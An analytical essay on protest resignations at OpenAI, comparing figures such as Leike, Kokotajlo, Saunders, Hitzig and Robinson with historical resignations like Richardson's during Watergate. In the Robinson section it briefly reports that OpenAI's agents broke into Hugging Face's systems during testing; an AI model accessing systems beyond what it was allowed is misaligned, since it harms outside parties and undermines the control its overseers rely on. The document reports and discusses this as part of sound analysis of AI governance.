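The best-known study of protest resignations is *Resignation in Protest* (1975), which Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck wrote in the aftermath of Vietnam and Watergate. They counted an official as a protest resigner if he criticised the government in a way that was "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable", from six months before he left to two years after. That generous window would include Suchir Balaji, who left OpenAI in August 2024 and went public in October.

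The table gives their figures for the twentieth century, which come from a review by Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigners who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protest resigners who regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

In the United States, officials who resigned quietly were nearly seven times as likely to regain their old rank as those who protested publicly, and about three times as likely to return to government at all (35.8% against 11.8%). Weisband and Franck blamed an American ethic of "team play". British ministers keep their seats in Parliament when they resign, which gives them a platform and a political base. Weisband and Franck wanted to copy this with a constitutional amendment requiring cabinet members to come from Congress and keep their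 seats.

Shapiro doubted that one could conclude much from the figures, because a protester might fail to return for reasons other than the protest, such as another party taking office or no longer wanting a government job. He also pointed out that quiet resigners, like protesters, did better in Britain, so part of the gap between the two countries reflects how British politics works. That is true, but it does not explain why protesters did so much worse than quiet resigners in only one country.

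Jurist's *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* (2017) cited the book when it warned that anyone who hoped to work at a high level in Washington again should not resign in protest. Even so, Clark (2022), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, counted more than a hundred principled resignations among federal officials in Donald Trump's first administration.

Like the British ministers, AI researchers have somewhere to go when they resign. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI in public and was working at Anthropic soon afterwards. A job offer from a rival makes protest easier but slightly less convincing.

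### Resignation as pressure

According to the pressure view, giving up a good job shows outsiders that a concern matters a lot to the person raising it. They can't easily tell this from a complaint alone, because complaining requires little sacrifice. Daniel Kokotajlo put most of his family's wealth at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit contract. An insider has also seen things that journalists and legislators have not, and is freer to talk about some of it after leaving. For the pressure to work, someone with power over the organisation has to act on what they hear, or its leaders have to change course before that happens.

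Weisband and Franck argued that each protest resignation improves public debate, "quite regardless" of whether it changes a policy or whether the protester is right. This claim about democracy is much easier to defend than the claim that resignations change organisations.

Their best example does both. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor. Richardson resigned instead, as did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. Shapiro, a critic of the book, accepted that the two men helped force Nixon to give up the White House tapes, brought about the appointment of a new special prosecutor and set the impeachment inquiry in motion.

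Anthony Eden had less success. He resigned as British foreign secretary in 1938 over the appeasement of the dictators, but the policy continued. Eden condemned it but, Shapiro noted, stayed silent about the incident that had led him to quit, in which the prime minister rebuffed a secret diplomatic approach from President Roosevelt. Eden also lacked powerful allies. The opposition could do little until the next election, whereas the Congress alarmed by Richardson's resignation had the power to impeach the president.

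The clearest support for this view at OpenAI is that leaving seems to have freed people to speak. In August 2024 Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, wrote to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes them as saying that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith". Current employees would probably not have sent that letter. The governor still vetoed the bill the next month.

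Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had considered leaving before the November 2023 board crisis and that "in retrospect, I should have just done it". He did not say that an earlier exit would have changed the company. People who leave may have more influence elsewhere. An April 2026 conference paper, *Quitting in Protest, but to Where?*, used LinkedIn data on US federal employees and found that those motivated by policy moved disproportionately to non-profits, where they continued to influence policy.

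The main objection is that people who resign in protest are unreliable sources about their own cases. Shapiro wrote that a resigner "is seeking to justify as well as to explain". For example, few people knew that Richardson had spent the week before his resignation helping the White House to restrain Cox. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because a government that cannot reveal the facts will often attack the critic instead, and the public learns little from either side. OpenAI's classified work could easily lead to the same kind of dispute.

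Weisband and Franck answered by comparing protest with its likely alternative, leaks. An anonymous leak may be just as slanted, and readers cannot judge the motives of someone they cannot identify. This is a fair reply on reliability, but it does not show that protest is effective. Josh Paul left the US State Department in October 2023, after 11 years in the bureau that vets arms transfers, because Israel was using American weapons in ways that killed large numbers of civilians in Gaza. He gave up his job, knew the subject and protested very publicly, but Diplomatic Academy's *Resign or Remain* (2024) still questioned whether such a resignation could change policy.

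### Resignation as a drain

The drain view is Hirschman's railway argument applied to staff. The employees who care most about a problem are the first to find it unbearable and leave. Those who stay, and those hired to replace the people who left, object less. Outside critics cannot make up for the loss because they do not attend the meetings, see the test results or have a say in launches.

Kokotajlo supplied much of the evidence for this, although he had quit himself. He told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety, and only about 16 were left by August 2024. He thought those who left had not coordinated and were "sort of individually giving up". He also warned of groupthink among those who stayed, because what counts as a reasonable opinion at the company "is shaped by what the majority thinks" and by people's incentives. On this account, each departure makes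 the next objection seem slightly less reasonable to those who remain.

The most committed people may not always go first. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) models the US civil service, and in its model the officials most likely to quit are moderates who care about policy. Those with more extreme opinions may stay and wait for a friendlier president. After power has changed hands a few times, the agencies are left with extremists and "slackers", meaning poor performers. OpenAI has no scheduled change of leader, so its strongest dissenters have less reason to stay, and the greater worry is that it would be left with slackers.

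Watergate also provides a good argument for staying. After Richardson and Ruckelshaus resigned, the order to fire Cox passed to Robert Bork, the solicitor general. Bork opposed the order and thought about resigning, but he carried it out. He later told a congressional subcommittee that the White House had made up its mind, and that his refusal would only "badly cripple" the Justice Department. Both men who had resigned thought he should remain in office if he fired Cox. Bork then kept the special prosecutor's staff at work and appointed Cox's successor, so the investigation seems to have needed his staying as well as the resignations.

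Critics of the drain view reply that keeping a job is different from keeping influence. Hirschman saw this in the Johnson administration during the Vietnam War. Officials who regularly opposed the war were tolerated as dissenters, and the president greeted one of them as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Their objections were predictable and easy to discount, and hearing them let everyone else feel that the debate had been fair. Clark discusses the philosopher David Luban's related distinction between "desk mitigators", who stay in office to soften a harmful policy, and "desk perpetrators", who help carry it out from behind a desk, though the same official can be both.

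Kokotajlo's account suggests that OpenAI's safety staff had lost influence before they left. He said the company was increasingly marginalising them, and he described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on AGI risks. If he was right, OpenAI lost expertise when they left, but not much effective opposition.

Defenders of staying can answer that influence may return, as Bork's did within weeks, and that only someone still inside can use it. They can also cite Kokotajlo's remark that some safety researchers had moved to other OpenAI teams where they could continue similar work. Leike apparently hoped that those who stayed could still do something, writing in his parting message to them, "I believe you can 'ship' the cultural change that's needed" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). He was using a protest resignation to encourage voice inside the company, which suggests that the two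 are not strict alternatives.

### Resignation as turnover

On the turnover view, neither of the other two views explains most departures. AI companies grow fast, reorganise often and compete for the same few people, so employees often leave. Most who leave never mention safety. Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with Leike and left the same week, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Those who leave over safety may simply disagree with their colleagues about an uncertain future.

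Goldman reported that the respected researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought safety advocates had exaggerated the threat from AI, and that AGI was still decades away. That forecast dates from August 2024 and deserves less weight after two years of rapid progress. But the turnover view does not depend on it, because two people can expect AGI soon and still disagree about whether a particular lab is being careful enough.

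The last part of the argument is that OpenAI has its own means of finding and fixing problems. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk". The spokesperson also called "rigorous debate" about AI risks "crucial". When Leike quit, Altman wrote that "he's right we have a lot more to do". Altman and Greg Brockman then published a joint reply citing the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's written policy on testing models for severe risks and deciding whether to release them. They said that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, and that it was fine if this delayed releases.

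These statements appear sincere, but a careless company would say the same things. When Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that AI companies in general do not necessarily give safety the attention it deserves "by default", partly because their private interests differ from society's. He added that companies struggle to make credible safety commitments and outsiders struggle to verify them, which encourages "corner-cutting". If he is right, internal processes need outside pressure to work well, and resignations are one possible source of it.

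Clusters of exits are the other difficulty. Tech Brew (2026) accepted that turnover at big tech firms is normal, but argued that so many prominent departures from AI companies in a short time pointed to a bigger ethical problem. Kokotajlo estimated that about 14 people had left a group of 30, most of them in 2024. At a turnover rate of 20% a year, a group that size would lose about four people between January and late August.

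If his figures are roughly right, that is far too many to be ordinary turnover, but some of the 14 may not have left in protest. OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team in May, rivals were hiring, and people often follow their managers. Outsiders may not even learn whether someone quit or was forced out. When Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left Elon Musk's company xAI in early 2026, Tech Brew described their farewells as amicable, while Musk made it sound as though he had pushed them out.

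### Where the views part

A single resignation can both put pressure on a company and drain it of internal critics. Kokotajlo's did some of each, freeing him to criticise OpenAI in public but leaving one fewer critic inside. The pressure and drain views mainly disagree about which effect is larger. That depends on how much influence the person had before leaving, who took over their work, and whether anyone with power over the company was listening. A respected manager who can still delay a launch gives up far more influence by quitting than a researcher whom nobody consults.

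The turnover view differs from the other two about what would have happened without the resignations. OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee the same month Leike resigned. Someone who holds the pressure view will suspect that the company was responding to criticism, while someone who holds the turnover view will think it was growing and added the oversight it needed. Both would expect a new committee, so its existence doesn't show which view is right.

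When an employee leaves quietly, OpenAI's critics suspect that fear or the old exit contracts kept them silent, while on the turnover view the employee probably had no complaint.

### Four tests for crediting a resignation

Timing is the easiest test to apply. A resignation cannot cause a decision that the company has already made, so Kalinowski gets no credit for the March amendment. But an employee may have spent months objecting or threatening to leave, and that pressure can produce a change before the resignation. Where there is evidence of earlier objections, the test should use their date instead of the resignation date.

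Crediting a resignation with a change also requires tracing a route from the person who left to the people who made the change. Richardson's route ran through Congress. In a company, it might run through a director who took up the complaint, an attorney general who asked about it, or colleagues who threatened to follow. The best evidence is a document or a witness connecting the steps. A new policy that resembles the resigner's demands is only suggestive, because many critics usually demand the same thing.

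The company's stated reason is some evidence of whether a resignation had influence, but not strong evidence. Executives may not want to admit that quitting works, in case more people try it. They may also exaggerate how closely they listen to staff. An explanation is most useful when it is awkward for the company, such as an admission that a former employee had exposed a real fault. A company's silence about a resignation is only weak evidence that the resignation had no influence.

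The hardest test is usually ruling out other causes. Lawsuits, regulators, press investigations, lost customers and cost-cutting can all change a company's behaviour, often in the same few weeks, so the change might have come at about the same time if the person had stayed. Comparing companies is a partial check on this. If several labs adopted the same policy in the same season and only one had a resignation, the resignation probably was not necessary.

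A change can't be credited to the resignation if the timing doesn't fit. If only the timing fits, the resignation is a possible influence. Saying that it contributed requires evidence of how it led to the change, and calling it the main cause also requires that the rival causes look weak. This standard will miss some real effects, such as a talented person who reads a resignation letter and never applies, or an executive who becomes more careful without saying why.

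The same standard applies to claims that resignations do harm. If safety work shrinks after a researcher leaves, the departure may have caused the decline, or an earlier management decision may have caused both. Leike said his team had been struggling to get computing power for months before he resigned, so his departure cannot explain that shortage.

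## Resignations over safety, governance and mission

OpenAI's critics have wanted different things, so judging whether the company gave way to someone who resigned requires knowing what that person wanted. Some thought the company was building dangerous systems without enough care. Others objected to how it made decisions, what it let researchers publish or how it planned to make money. A few people who usually appear on lists of safety resignations never publicly objected to anything.

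### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei's departure as vice-president of research became public in December 2020. His sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and several other colleagues left around the same time, and the group founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI said that it supported Amodei and his colleagues in planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research, and neither side presented the departures as a protest.

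Explaining the departure to Fortune in 2023, Amodei said his group at OpenAI had believed that AI models would keep improving with more computing power, and that making them bigger was not enough without work on safety. On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, he rejected the popular explanations that the group had left over Microsoft's investment or because it disliked selling AI. He said the disagreement was about how to do it, and that he thought it was "incredibly unproductive" to argue with someone else's vision.

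The group made no public demands of OpenAI. They left and built a competitor, which is close to pure exit in Hirschman's sense. By the time Amodei explained why he left, he was running that competitor and had a commercial interest in seeming more careful than OpenAI. His account is plausible, but a statement made when he left would have been stronger evidence. Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models, also left that winter but started a separate research nonprofit.

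### Saunders, Kokotajlo and Leike

The three best-known safety resignations of 2024 came within about three months of one another, but some of those who resigned spoke up much sooner than others.

William Saunders had worked on AI alignment at OpenAI for three years when he resigned in February 2024. He said little at first, but on a podcast that July he explained that he used to ask himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic. Apollo's engineers took large risks but had enough redundancy to bring the crew of Apollo 13 home after an explosion. The Titanic's builders worked hard on safety too, but they trusted the ship so much that it sailed with too few lifeboats. Saunders said he "really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI," but he had come to think that OpenAI was putting new products first.

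He testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods, he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Unlike the Titanic comparison, this claim is specific enough for an auditor to check. He wanted independent testing of AI models and protection for employees who report dangers, and he doubted that OpenAI would be ready for AGI in time.

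Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April 2024. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had quit OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". This was a prediction about the company's future conduct, so nothing it had done by then could prove him right or wrong. He told Fortune that his doubts about OpenAI's culture began before the board crisis of November 2023, but that the removal of three directors focused on AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal". He also felt that Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since then, though he admitted that he could not see what was happening behind the scenes. He is a more reliable source on how the company treated its safety researchers, because he was one of them.

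In June 2024 Kokotajlo and Saunders signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, with 11 other current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI. They asked companies not to punish criticism about risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to report concerns to boards and regulators. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial. It said it already had an anonymous hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee.

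Jan Leike, who was much more senior, gave no reason when he resigned on 15 May 2024, hours after Ilya Sutskever. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, wrote that the recent exits had raised questions about whether the safety team was "gradually being hollowed out". Two days later, Leike explained on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", and that they had reached a breaking point. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote.

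Leike added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Yet OpenAI had publicly promised the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Leike wrote that OpenAI "must become a safety-first AGI company", and he wanted it to spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring, preparing for future models and studying AI's effects on society.

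When Altman and Brockman replied, neither publicly disputed Leike's claim about computing power. Their silence does not confirm the claim, but if OpenAI had figures that refuted it, the company would have had good reason to publish them.

### Adler and the race between labs

Steven Adler left in mid-November 2024, after four years of safety work that included testing models for dangerous capabilities. He announced his departure on X in late January 2025, writing that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". He called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" and said that no lab had a solution to AI alignment. He argued that even a lab that wanted to be responsible would face pressure to speed up if others cut corners. He hoped that labs would be candid about the safety regulation they needed.

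Adler criticised the whole industry and did not say that OpenAI's conduct had made him leave, so his resignation was not quite a protest, although the press treated it as one. If he was right about the race, no concession from OpenAI alone would have addressed his concerns.

Adler later became more direct. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems associated with ChatGPT and would relax some restrictions, including by allowing erotica for verified adults. Adler replied in The New York Times that people deserved more than the company's word. He asked it to publish regular figures, a narrower request than anything in his resignation post and a much easier one to meet. That same week, OpenAI had released estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning. Adler welcomed them but pointed out that they included no earlier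 months for comparison, so readers could not tell whether anything had improved.

### Robinson and the case against trial and error

David Robinson's essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", appeared in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). These reports describe what OpenAI's tests found and which safeguards it added before a release. According to Bot Mutiny, he wrote that he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company".

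Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves its guardrails in response. He argued that "this approach, by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable".

If each launch has a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one is about 46% over 12 launches and 87% over 40. OpenAI can lower the odds by learning from its mistakes, but under this method it often has to make the mistake first. The growing scale of failures is the bigger worry. If failures became half as frequent but each did ten times as much damage, the expected harm would be five times higher.

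There is a decent case for iterative deployment as long as failures stay small enough to recover from. People use AI in ways that no laboratory can predict, so a company that releases models gradually may discover problems while they are still small, and governments and the public get time to adapt. Holding everything back for one huge release could be worse. Robinson, who wrote that "the time for trial and error is over," thought failures were becoming less likely to stay recoverable.

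Robinson's chief example was an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Сизов's account in Ukrainian, Robinson argued that a place where such things can happen is the wrong place to grow minds that may be smarter than people and may not do what people want.

The incident happened during testing, so it is not a clear example of "iterative deployment", which normally refers to public releases. Better containment of the test systems might have prevented it, but delaying a launch would not have. The incident does support his broader complaint that OpenAI runs powerful systems first and discovers the weaknesses in its controls afterwards.

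Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants and use layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

Layers of backup are powerful because their failure rates multiply. If a system has three barriers that each fail once in 100 times, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together only once in a million times. But failures often aren't independent. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out most of the nuclear plant's backup generators. An AI company could make a similar mistake by using one model to monitor another with the same blind spots. Adding more layers would then make the system look safer than it was.

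The comparison is also difficult because engineers understand reactor physics well enough to list many of the ways a plant might fail, while nobody has an equally good theory of how advanced AI models behave. Robinson seems to accept this, since he warned that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of alignment. He said companies should put more emphasis on safety expertise and research before they develop more capable systems. That is reasonable, but they would be adopting the nuclear industry's caution before they understand their systems as well as it understands reactors.

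Nuclear power and aviation also learned a great deal from accidents. The US nuclear industry created its own body to inspect plants and set standards after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Both industries are distinctive because outsiders investigate their failures and regulators can stop them from operating. This is in slight tension with Robinson's view, reported by The News International, that the problem was the culture and not a missing rule. Careful habits at a nuclear plant owe a lot to rules and to the regulator that enforces them.

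Robinson called his former colleagues "smart" and hard-working. He blamed the pace, writing that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it rushed from launch to launch. A week later he repeated his criticism in a radio interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026).

OpenAI replied that it made sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Earlier that week, it had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed OpenAI's own safety tests. The company was also tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

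That decision is evidence that the company can stop. It came before Robinson published, so his essay cannot have caused it. But most of the measures OpenAI listed in response were repairs to weaknesses it had already found. Robinson had criticised that pattern and asked for a different way of working.

Robinson also joined a debate already under way. In September a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic quit, warning that the two companies were gambling with people's lives. Dario Amodei then published a plan for more cautious AI development, which Altman backed. Any later change in the industry's pace would therefore be hard to attribute to Robinson.

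### Decision-making and the freedom to publish

Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, gave notice on 14 May 2024, a few hours before she heard that Sutskever and Leike were leaving. She announced her resignation on X eight days later and stressed that she had decided independently. News of their departures could not have prompted hers, although many people saw that month's exits as a wave in which one departure set off the next. All three may still have been reacting to the same conditions.

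Krueger shared Leike's concerns and added her own. She wanted OpenAI to improve "foundational things" such as decision-making, accountability, transparency and policy enforcement, and to do more about its technology's effects on inequality, rights and the environment. She also warned that tech companies can weaken their critics by dividing them. She was presumably thinking of the long-running quarrel between people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about future catastrophes. Altman and Brockman had replied to Leike before she went public, so they were not responding to her.

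Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years. He wanted to influence AI from outside the industry, where he could be more independent and choose his own research topics. OpenAI had become so prominent that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. He accepted that companies need some limits on publication and had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too tight for him.

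According to Brundage, OpenAI was not ready for AGI, a view that Obsolete's *End of an Era* reported near the top of its story. He also thought that neither other labs nor the world were ready, and that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that whether the labs and the world were on course to be ready depended on safety culture, regulation and the difficulty of the technical problems, among other things. He called recent additions to OpenAI's board "steps in the right direction", and OpenAI said that it fully supported his decision to leave. He had criticised one of its policies, but so mildly that "protest" seems too strong a word.

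Rosie Campbell worked on Brundage's team, which OpenAI closed when he left. She announced her departure at the end of November 2024 by publishing her farewell message to colleagues. She believed she could pursue the mission more effectively from outside, and had been "unsettled by some of the shifts" of the previous year and by the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture. She asked remaining colleagues to remember that the mission was not simply to build AGI but to make sure it benefited humanity, and warned that OpenAI's approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems. Hers is a borderline case because, although she criticised the company's direction in public, her main reason for leaving was that her team no longer existed.

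Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025. In December, Wired reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. In a parting message to colleagues, Cunningham described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. He later joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI said its economists did rigorous work and studied disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had told staff the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that as a leading developer of AI it also had to help solve the problems it studied.

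Cunningham objected inside the company, and the public learned of it from the press, so his departure counts here as a critical exit but not a protest resignation. His objection still supports other accounts. Kokotajlo had told Fortune that the "lobbying wings of OpenAI" were influencing what researchers could publish, and Brundage found the limits on publishing too tight. The three men worked on different subjects and left over about 17 months, so their agreement is better evidence of a real problem than any one of their statements. However, none of them published the papers or review comments that would show how the company had intervened.

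### Objections to the business

Suchir Balaji, a researcher who helped gather training data for OpenAI's models, left in August 2024 after nearly four years. He told The New York Times that October that the company's use of copyrighted work broke the law and that chatbots were damaging the websites and writers whose work they were trained on. "If you believe what I believe, you have to just leave the company," he said. OpenAI responded that it used publicly available data in ways protected by fair use, the US legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission.

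Zoë Hitzig, an economist and published poet, had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models. She resigned over advertising on 9 February 2026, the day the company began testing adverts in ChatGPT, and explained why in a New York Times essay two days later, according to *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (Edwards, 2026).

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) noted that Hitzig did not think adverts were bad in themselves, since AI models are expensive to run. She worried about what they might do to the company over time. People tell ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs, often because they think it has no agenda. A business that sells advertising can earn more if users spend longer with its product and it knows more about them. Hitzig compared OpenAI with Facebook,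 which once promised people control over their data and a vote on its policies but later retreated from both.

OpenAI had promised in January to label adverts clearly, keep conversations private from advertisers, and not let adverts influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected the first adverts to follow these rules but feared that later ones would not, because the revenue would give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules".

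She suggested that companies that use AI to replace workers could pay extra to fund free access for everyone else. If OpenAI kept the adverts, she proposed, it could accept binding, independent oversight of how it used personal data, or hand control of that data to a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users. Of those who resigned in protest, she was probably the most specific about what the company should do instead. Her argument was also a forecast, and the adverts were too new to show whether it was right.

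### What Achiam, Heidecke and Bakalar said

OpenAI lost its chief futurist, its head of safety and its head of ethics in July 2026. Gizmodo joked about how often the company's safety leaders leave. None of the three publicly cited objections to the company's conduct as a reason for leaving.

Joshua Achiam came closest, though he had already said he had no specific reason for leaving. In a message to colleagues on his last day, he urged them not to forget the "all" in "all of humanity" and said he had just made a large gift to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty. He thought progress and safety belonged together and that risk was no reason to reject progress.

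Achiam wrote in the message that the power concentrated at OpenAI "will be like the power of a state", so the company needed more accountability than an ordinary business. He encouraged it to become "progressively more democratic" and eventually to give everyone some say in its work, though he admitted that nobody had a plan for doing this. He presented the request as a hope and signed off warmly, but it could be read as a criticism of OpenAI's present governance. The blogger thezvi published the message in full in *AI #179 Part 2* and praised it, but regretted that Achiam had ignored or played down the danger that AI could wipe out humanity.

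Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024. He told staff in July that he was leaving, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*. The explanations in press reports came mostly from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. In a memo quoted by Wired, Chen justified the reorganisation by saying that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Three months later, Robinson described the same pace as the problem, but Heidecke has not done so in any public statement.

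Even less is known about Chloé Bakalar's reasons. She was chief ethicist at Meta before joining OpenAI in August 2025. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, she left the following July without a public announcement, and the news came out in August. Free Press Journal reported that she had been OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and that the company had no replacement. OpenAI said that several teams shared its ethics work. Losing its only ethicist may well matter to the company, but that isn't evidence of why she left.

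### How Kalinowski compares

The table sets Kalinowski beside the six people whose objections to safety, governance or advertising were both public and clearly connected to their exits.

| Person | Position | Closeness to the matter in dispute | Main objection | Public request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalinowski | Led hardware and operations within robotics | No known part in the Pentagon agreement | Process: a rushed announcement without defined guardrails | Nothing specific |
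| Saunders | Safety researcher | Worked on alignment for three years | Substance: products ahead of safety | Independent testing and protection for employees who report dangers |
| Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | Close to safety work, far from the boardroom | Substance: OpenAI would not act responsibly near AGI | Freedom for employees to warn about risks |
| Krueger | Policy researcher | Worked on AI policy | Mostly process: weak decision-making and accountability | Improvement in a list of areas |
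| Leike | Executive and co-leader of Superalignment | Ran the team that he said lacked computing power | Substance: the company's priorities | Much more effort on safety and security |
| Hitzig | Researcher | Worked on how OpenAI built and priced its models | Substance: the incentives that adverts create | Other funding, or independent control of user data |
| Robinson | Led transparency work on the safety team | Oversaw 12 launch reports | Both: too little care, and the culture behind it | Safeguards like those of nuclear plants |

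Kalinowski was more senior than most of the others who resigned, though not as senior as Leike. NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public, gave her title as "member of technical staff". OpenAI uses that title, which sounds junior, so widely that it indicates little about rank. She managed teams and was well known in her field, which helps explain why her resignation received so much coverage. Her authority was in hardware, not in military policy or AI safety.

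Kalinowski was also the furthest from the decision she criticised. Leike could describe his own team's shortage of computing power, and Robinson had seen the evidence behind 12 launches, but Kalinowski did not claim inside knowledge of the Pentagon negotiations. This matters less because outsiders could check most of her complaint, and Altman had already conceded that the deal was rushed. In another statement about the deal, quoted by PC Gamer, he said there were many areas where "we don't yet understand the tradeoffs required for safety" and promised to work through them "slowly" with the Pentagon. That promise is hard to reconcile with the speed of the announcement.

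Her focus on process is closest to Krueger's, though Krueger named weaknesses across the company and Kalinowski criticised a single decision. An objection to process can be right even when the decision turns out well. It is also easier for a company to accept, because OpenAI could consult more people before its next sensitive deal without giving up the current one. Leike and Hitzig, by contrast, were asking it to change how it spent or earned money.

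Unlike the others in the table, Kalinowski did not publicly ask OpenAI to do anything in particular. She thought the decision needed more deliberation, but did not say how much, by whom or with what result. An observer can check whether OpenAI has put user data under independent control, as Hitzig proposed, much more easily than whether it has deliberated enough.

She was also among the friendliest towards the people she was leaving. Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI* said that the departure was not acrimonious but that its timing might cause some soul-searching at the company. Her restraint made it hard for OpenAI to dismiss her as a disgruntled former employee. It also let the company restate its red lines without thanking anyone or having to refuse a demand.

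## The cofounders and ordinary turnover

Two of OpenAI's eleven cofounders still run it, Sam Altman as chief executive and Greg Brockman as president. A third, Wojciech Zaremba, works for the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The other eight have left, six of them by the end of 2018, before OpenAI had a profit-making arm. Of the eight, only Elon Musk has publicly accused OpenAI of betraying its purpose, but people who think it abandoned its mission often cite the number who left.

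### Where the eleven went

Siegler's *OpenAI Generates More Turmoil*, from August 2024, lists how long each of the eleven had stayed. The table extends his list to December 2026.

| Cofounder | Left OpenAI | Reason given at the time | Later work | Public objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pamela Vagata | About 2016 | None widely reported | Stripe, then investing | None known |
| Trevor Blackwell | 2017 | None widely reported | Not established | None known |
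| Vicki Cheung | 2017 | None widely reported | Lyft, then a start-up | None known |
| Andrej Karpathy | 2017, and again in February 2024 | A job at Tesla; later, personal projects | Tesla, an education start-up, Anthropic | None known |
| Elon Musk | 2018 (left the board) | Possible conflict with Tesla's AI work | xAI | Yes, years later |
| Durk Kingma | 2018 | None widely reported | Google, then Anthropic | None known |
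| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | A personally meaningful project | Safe Superintelligence | Not on leaving; criticised Altman under oath later |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | Alignment research and hands-on work | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab | No, and he denied having one |
| Wojciech Zaremba | March 2026 (moved to the Foundation) | A new programme to lead | OpenAI Foundation | None known |
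| Greg Brockman | Still there | | | |
| Sam Altman | Still there | | | |

In 2018 OpenAI said Musk was leaving to avoid a conflict of interest, but the 2026 trial of his lawsuit brought out a struggle for power. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), the founders had decided that they needed a for-profit entity to attract talent and raise money, and Musk, who had donated $38 million, wanted to control it. The others refused. Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", Fortune (2026) reported. Musk said he had known about the early for-profit discussions but that Altman had reassured him OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. If the other founders are right, Musk objected more to lacking control of a for-profit OpenAI than to the change itself.

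Karpathy has left OpenAI twice without criticising the company. When he joined Anthropic in May 2026, he wrote that the next few years of work on language models would be "especially formative" and that he wanted to "get back to R&D", according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). He is helping to start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training Claude, which suggests that he did not leave OpenAI because he thought AI was moving too fast.

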